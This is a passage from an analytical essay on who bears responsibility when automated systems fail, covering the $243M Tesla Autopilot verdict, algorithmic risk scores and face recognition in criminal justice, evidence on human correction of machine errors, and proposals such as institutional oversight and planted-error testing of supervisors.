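Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit and in November 2026 was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

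Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding doesn't rule out punitive damages, because someone can cause a minority of the harm and still behave badly enough to deserve punishment. Tesla argues more specifically that Florida law requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court had rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence earlier in 2025.

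Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. The cap would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support applying the cap if the court doesn't overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

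The verdict shows that a jury can hold the manufacturer responsible as well as the driver, even when the driver admits he was not watching the road. But it came more than six years after the crash, and the victims had to fight for evidence that Tesla held. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. In its August motion, Tesla had called the accusation of a cover-up false. Without a researcher's help, a driver may be unable to show what the car detected.

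### Settlements in 2026

Most cases never reach a jury. In 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in Arizona involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The crash had helped prompt NHTSA's inquiry into how the system performs in poor visibility. Electrek reports that seven months after the crash, the day after filing the required crash report, Tesla began developing an update to detect degraded visibility.

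In August, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Kang, 2026) reported another settlement, over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

Settlements can compensate families sooner and spare them a trial they might lose, but they don't produce a public finding about how much of the fault lay with the driver. The few cases that reach a jury may be unusual, so researchers can't use those verdicts to estimate how responsibility is usually shared.

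### Immunity in criminal justice

People wronged by a court or police force usually have fewer options than car crash victims. American judges cannot be sued for damages over their judicial decisions, even careless ones. If a judge jails someone because of a misleading risk score, that person can ask for a review, but will find it very hard to prove that the score was wrong and is unlikely to receive any money for the days spent in jail.

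Police officers have a weaker protection called qualified immunity. They don't have to pay damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. This can favour officers who use new technology, because there may be few earlier rulings about it. The ruling that let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed shows that this protection has limits. Even when a claim succeeds, the officer's employer often pays, as Detroit did in Robert Williams's case.

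Developers of these tools can also be hard to sue. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the PSA after a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. A car is plainly a product, which is partly why the Benavides family could sue over Autopilot's design, while a similar suit over a risk score would be difficult.

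Face recognition companies can also point out that they tell users to confirm every match. Green notes that after Williams's arrest, representatives of the three companies that supplied Detroit's system blamed its users. Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Both officers had ignored obvious checks, so disciplining them was not simply scapegoating. But neither had decided to give detectives a tool that the chief thought was usually wrong.

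A judge can shift some of the blame for releasing a defendant onto the algorithm by pointing to its lenient recommendation, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

### How oversight can protect a poor tool

Green argues that when people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it does further harm. The requirement reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, and it shifts accountability from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. He thinks this shift would be harmful even if the oversight worked, because leaders and vendors would still be less accountable for their own decisions.

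An agency can then promote an algorithm as better than human judgement and defend it by pointing to the humans who check it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person must review.

Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*. If a judge may use a COMPAS score only to support a sentence they would have chosen anyway, the score serves no purpose, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This criticism applies best to decisions about prison, because the court also allowed judges to use COMPAS when setting the conditions of supervision, where a score could openly change the result.

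Agencies can also cause the inattention they later blame on their staff. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research linking systems that gave people direct answers to greater reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong answers, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A manager who rewards staff for working quickly with such a system shares responsibility for the errors they miss.

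Green concludes that no oversight could make Detroit's use of face recognition acceptable and that only a ban would solve the problem. His argument about accountability doesn't require that conclusion. If officers must find independent evidence before an arrest, a false match should usually waste their time rather than put someone in jail. The leaders who write and enforce that rule can then be judged on whether it works.

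### The case for blaming the supervisor

A driver who agrees to supervise a car and then looks at a phone breaks a promise that other people's safety depends on. Benavides and Angulo never agreed to rely on Autopilot or on McGee. In the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better able than Tesla to prevent it, as the victims' own expert acknowledged. Tesla had influenced the situation earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would work and how it would respond to drivers who kept ignoring its warnings.

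Blaming drivers may also deter inattention they can control, such as picking up a phone, but it can't deter the vigilance decrement, which is involuntary. Penalties also need to be likely and hard to evade. Lockouts became rarer as Mueller's Tesla drivers learned the rules, and McGee could cancel a lockout by stopping briefly. Prosecution is a much harsher penalty, but it usually comes only after a crash, which drivers already have good reason to fear.

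The same reasoning applies to manufacturers. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 per car and prevents an average of $200 in harm. If the manufacturer expects to pay for only a third of the harm, the safeguard saves the company about $67, which is less than it costs. The manufacturer then has no financial reason to add the safeguard unless customers or regulators demand it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the Eleventh Circuit that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

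Liability can also be too high. The damages against Tesla in *Benavides* are nearly twice the victims' losses, which the jury valued at $129 million. If companies expected to pay that much after every crash, they might add safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, or withdraw useful features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns of this and notes that some safeguards carry risks of their own. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it.

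The Chamber also says that the verdict could lead to more deaths by discouraging technology like Autopilot. That depends on whether such technology saves lives. IIHS concluded that partial automation in Nissans and BMWs is a convenience rather than a safety feature. If the same is true of Autopilot, a manufacturer that withdrew it for fear of lawsuits would make driving less convenient but not more dangerous.

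## When does human correction work, and what can replace it?

Penalizing supervisors for missed errors can prevent harm only if they could have caught those errors. Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave call workers wrong risk scores.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

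When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016 the workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated from records such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

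The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool could treat a family with a record as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to test whether workers corrected the tool's errors in real cases.

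Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. They also caught errors in the other direction. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases in this range whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases, so the workers had evidently picked out families who needed help.

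They did take the tool into account to some extent. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, up from 58 per cent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also showed them only a score, without its inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

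The fault gave the workers an unusual advantage, because they had the right facts and the tool had the wrong ones. The study doesn't show that they could tell when the tool drew a poor conclusion from correct facts, which is the harder problem a judge faces when reading a PSA score. The workers also seem to have made up for the fault without discovering it, so correcting individual cases can't replace testing the tool. They did little to correct scores that were too high, except for the highest scores.

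De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found a different imbalance. Judges tended to discount a recommended sentence when clerical mistakes made it too harsh, but they were more likely to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders. People may most readily correct the kind of error they already worry about.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

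*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

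The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In two tasks, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

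Reviewers of any machine face the same override test as judges, and must correct more errors than they add. If *e* is the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, review helps only when:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its correct outputs, a ratio of 12. Review reduces total errors only if this ratio exceeds the number of correct outputs per error. If the machine is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the threshold is 9, and the reviewer fixes 6 errors while adding 4.5. If the machine improves and is wrong in only 5, the threshold rises to 19, and the same reviewer fixes 3 errors while adding 4.75. Drivers' corrections can help at a lower ratio, because a needless touch on the brake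 usually does little harm.

A reviewer also adds little if they make the same mistakes as the machine. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of such teams, that no method of combining two sets of answers can beat the better set if their errors are too closely correlated. People are not good at allowing for this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings when they were not.

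Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

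Comparing a supervised system with the better of the human or the machine alone matters only if both could do the job alone. Nobody may let a Level 2 car drive unsupervised, so its supervised performance has to be compared with ordinary driving. Similarly, where the law requires a judge to decide, a judge with a risk score should be compared with a judge without one. The Dane County trial found no clear gain in accuracy from giving judges the score.

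### What correction requires

The Allegheny workers had most of what a supervisor needs, while drivers and judges each lack something important.

| What the supervisor needs | Allegheny call worker | Level 2 driver | Judge with a risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call and the original records | A view of the road | A police account and often a short hearing |
| Time | Enough to open the records | Often seconds | Often minutes |
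| Feedback | Results exist only for investigated cases | Immediate | Late, and only for people released |
| Authority | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Full | Full |
| Errors frequent or visible enough to notice | Visible when records contradict the score | Visible but rare | Seldom visible |

Independent information is probably the most important of these, because without it a supervisor has no basis for correcting the machine, even if the other four are present. It helps explain why phone records expose a false face recognition match better than a second look at the photograph does, and why a minority of judges can outperform an algorithm. An organisation can protect this independence by requiring people to record their own decision before they see the machine's, which improved results in experiments Green cites. But this takes extra time, and drivers can't do it.

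Managers can also make staff's formal authority ineffective, as in Poland's job centres. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. According to EDPS, staff had the power to stop a wrong demand, but performance targets favoured issuing more demands, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

Supervisors also need to keep the skill that made them useful. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The mix of patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so the study can't prove that skill declined.

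Gan and Gan also modelled an organisation that decides how much staff practice to pay for. With an excellent automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails, because staff have stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, but they show how Bainbridge's ironies can arise even in an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of errors. The Allegheny workers had learned their job without the tool, so successors who learn the job with it may not correct it as well.

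### Removing the driver

If drivers can't supervise reliably, a company can try to build a car that doesn't need them to. Google took this approach early. Around 2013 it let employees use its prototype on motorways on condition that they watched the road, and it filmed them. Some used their phones or put on make-up, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under the name Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had stopped developing features that required a driver to take over, because drivers who stopped paying attention lost track of what was happening around them.

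According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, Waymo now runs nearly 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, and they cause 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is evidence that a car can do without a supervising driver where Waymo operates, but not that an ordinary Level 2 car would be safer with nobody watching.

Removing the driver took years of development, and it shifts some of the driver's work to other people. A taxi driver can wake a sleeping passenger by shaking their shoulder. In a robotaxi, a remote assistant tries to wake them through the car's speakers, and if that fails, company rules often require a call to the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first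 responders* (2026). Only about 3 per cent of them ended with a trip to hospital.

More seriously, no one is on board to deal with what the car's designers didn't foresee. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stranded Waymos, some of them blocking emergency crews. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to companies, saying that some driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances. It rejected the industry's usual explanation, writing that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Hollnagel and Dekker's point that people quietly fill a system's gaps applies here, since drivers made room for ambulances long before anyone counted this as part of a car's performance.

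Courts could similarly let an algorithm decide bail by itself where the law allows. Simulated results are promising, but a defendant who missed court because she was in hospital could not explain this to a human decision-maker.

### Giving the manufacturer more responsibility

Level 3 automation keeps a driver in the car but removes the duty to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Drivers had up to ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car made an emergency stop, according to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022). Level 3 also makes the manufacturer liable for an accident, rather than the driver as at Level 2, according to *Mercedes macht wohl Pause mit Fahrassistenz nach Level 3* (2026).

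Ten seconds is much more than a Level 2 driver can count on, but it won't be enough for everyone. The slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than twice as long. If a driver doesn't respond in time, the car would stop in its lane, which is safer than driving on unsupervised but has risks of its own.

The larger obstacle has been commercial. Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS, the two models that offered it. American buyers had to pay for the hardware plus $2,500 a year for a system that worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The German version eventually reached 95 km/h, but its computers had no capacity left for higher speeds, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie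 mehr*.

Mercedes now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can also steer through city junctions. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has admitted that Drive Pilot came too early and offered customers too little, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes is working on a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has not given a date.

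The new system can work in many more places partly because the driver once again handles whatever it can't. It also doesn't need lidar, the expensive laser sensors that Drive Pilot used. A manufacturer that accepts responsibility has good reason to restrict its system until it is confident in it, and customers may prefer a less restricted car that leaves the responsibility with them. Level 3 is therefore unlikely to replace Level 2 unless it becomes much cheaper or regulators make it harder to sell systems that need constant supervision.

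### Restricting where the machine works

A manufacturer can enforce limits on the use of its system without taking over the driver's responsibility. General Motors confined Super Cruise to mapped motorways from the start. A similar limit would have prevented George McGee from using Autopilot on the two-lane road in Key Largo where he hit a parked car, although he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

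Such limits stop drivers from using the system on some roads where it would usually have worked, as Drive Pilot's customers found. The limits also can't prevent failures in the conditions the designers approved, because a map that excludes city streets can't rule out a stopped car or sudden fog. Both of the BlueCruise cars that hit stationary vehicles in 2024 were on roads where Ford allowed the system to run.

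Ideally, a system would detect when it can't handle a situation, but the EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because software can be uncertain and still not stop or hand over control. In some of the crashes NHTSA examined, Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to detect poor visibility, so a rule requiring it to stop in fog would have depended on an ability it lacked.

Police can restrict their tools more easily, because they choose when to run a search. Detroit now searches faces only for serious crimes, which exposes fewer innocent people to a false match but doesn't make each search more accurate. Refusing to search blurred images would address the errors more directly, but investigators would lose some leads in cases where they have no others.

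### Institutional oversight

Most current policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as an official reviews its output. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require the agency to first show in writing that it should use the algorithm at all and that the planned human checks work.

Green would rule out some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate the tool became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion about individual circumstances the decision needs and how well independent tests support the algorithm. An algorithm with strong test results could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In intermediate cases, officials could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Researchers would first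 run cheap tests on members of the public, then test the officials who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring those officials after adoption.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval after a public meeting. Similarly, under The Parliament Magazine's proposal for randomised trials, nobody should use a system in its existing form if people can't prevent its biases.

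Good evidence that human oversight works would be expensive to get. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that testing it requires specialists, often takes several studies, and may have to be repeated whenever the software or staff change. A checklist is much cheaper, but it can confirm that overseers attended a course and have a stop button without showing that they catch errors. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running experiments where its results are unclear. That would save money, but a clear result on a poor checklist would still reveal little.

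The most serious difficulty is that officials go on deciding as before while an agency gathers evidence, and they may do worse than the tool would, as most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. This is true, but defendants benefit only if the agency makes one. It would be fairer to hold the existing practice to the same test as the proposed one.

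Public approval also doesn't make weak evidence stronger, since a council can vote for a popular tool that doesn't work. Its main value is accountability, because leaders who had signed a public justification would find it harder to blame a detective or clerk later. Advance testing has limits too, since a trial of the Allegheny tool with correct data would not have shown how workers would respond when its inputs were wrong.

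### Testing supervisors with planted errors

A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the supervisor catches, as airports do by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners also see threats more often this way and get feedback they would otherwise lack. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

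Planted targets can also improve detection of real ones. In four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare letters among similar shapes, such as a T among Ls. They found a larger share of these letters when displays with planted targets were added. In the last experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O, and 80 per cent of the planted targets were one of the two letters. Detection rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for that letter and from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

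This is a serious weakness for supervision, because the most dangerous errors may be those nobody thought to plant. A face recognition examiner who practises on clear photographs of look-alikes may get no better at rejecting a blurred one. Planted cases also take time from real work. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one display in six was planted, and a busy police unit or court would struggle to spare the time for that many.

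The tests need correct outputs as well as errors, or someone who rejected everything would get full marks. Gan and Gan recommend calculating d′, the measure of sensitivity from vigilance research:

d′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.6. One who catches 90 per cent with the same false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.9. A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so it can distinguish these two reviewers but could miss a gradual decline in one person's skill.

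Testing human supervisors with deliberate errors suits face recognition better than bail decisions, where nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong. Carmakers can't safely steer customers towards a barrier to see whether they react, so they would have to use simulators or test tracks, where people may behave differently.

Test results also need consequences. American nuclear regulators require reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who work fewer shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to normal duty. A police force could apply similar rules to the people who approve face recognition matches, but it would have to pay for their practice and do without those who failed.
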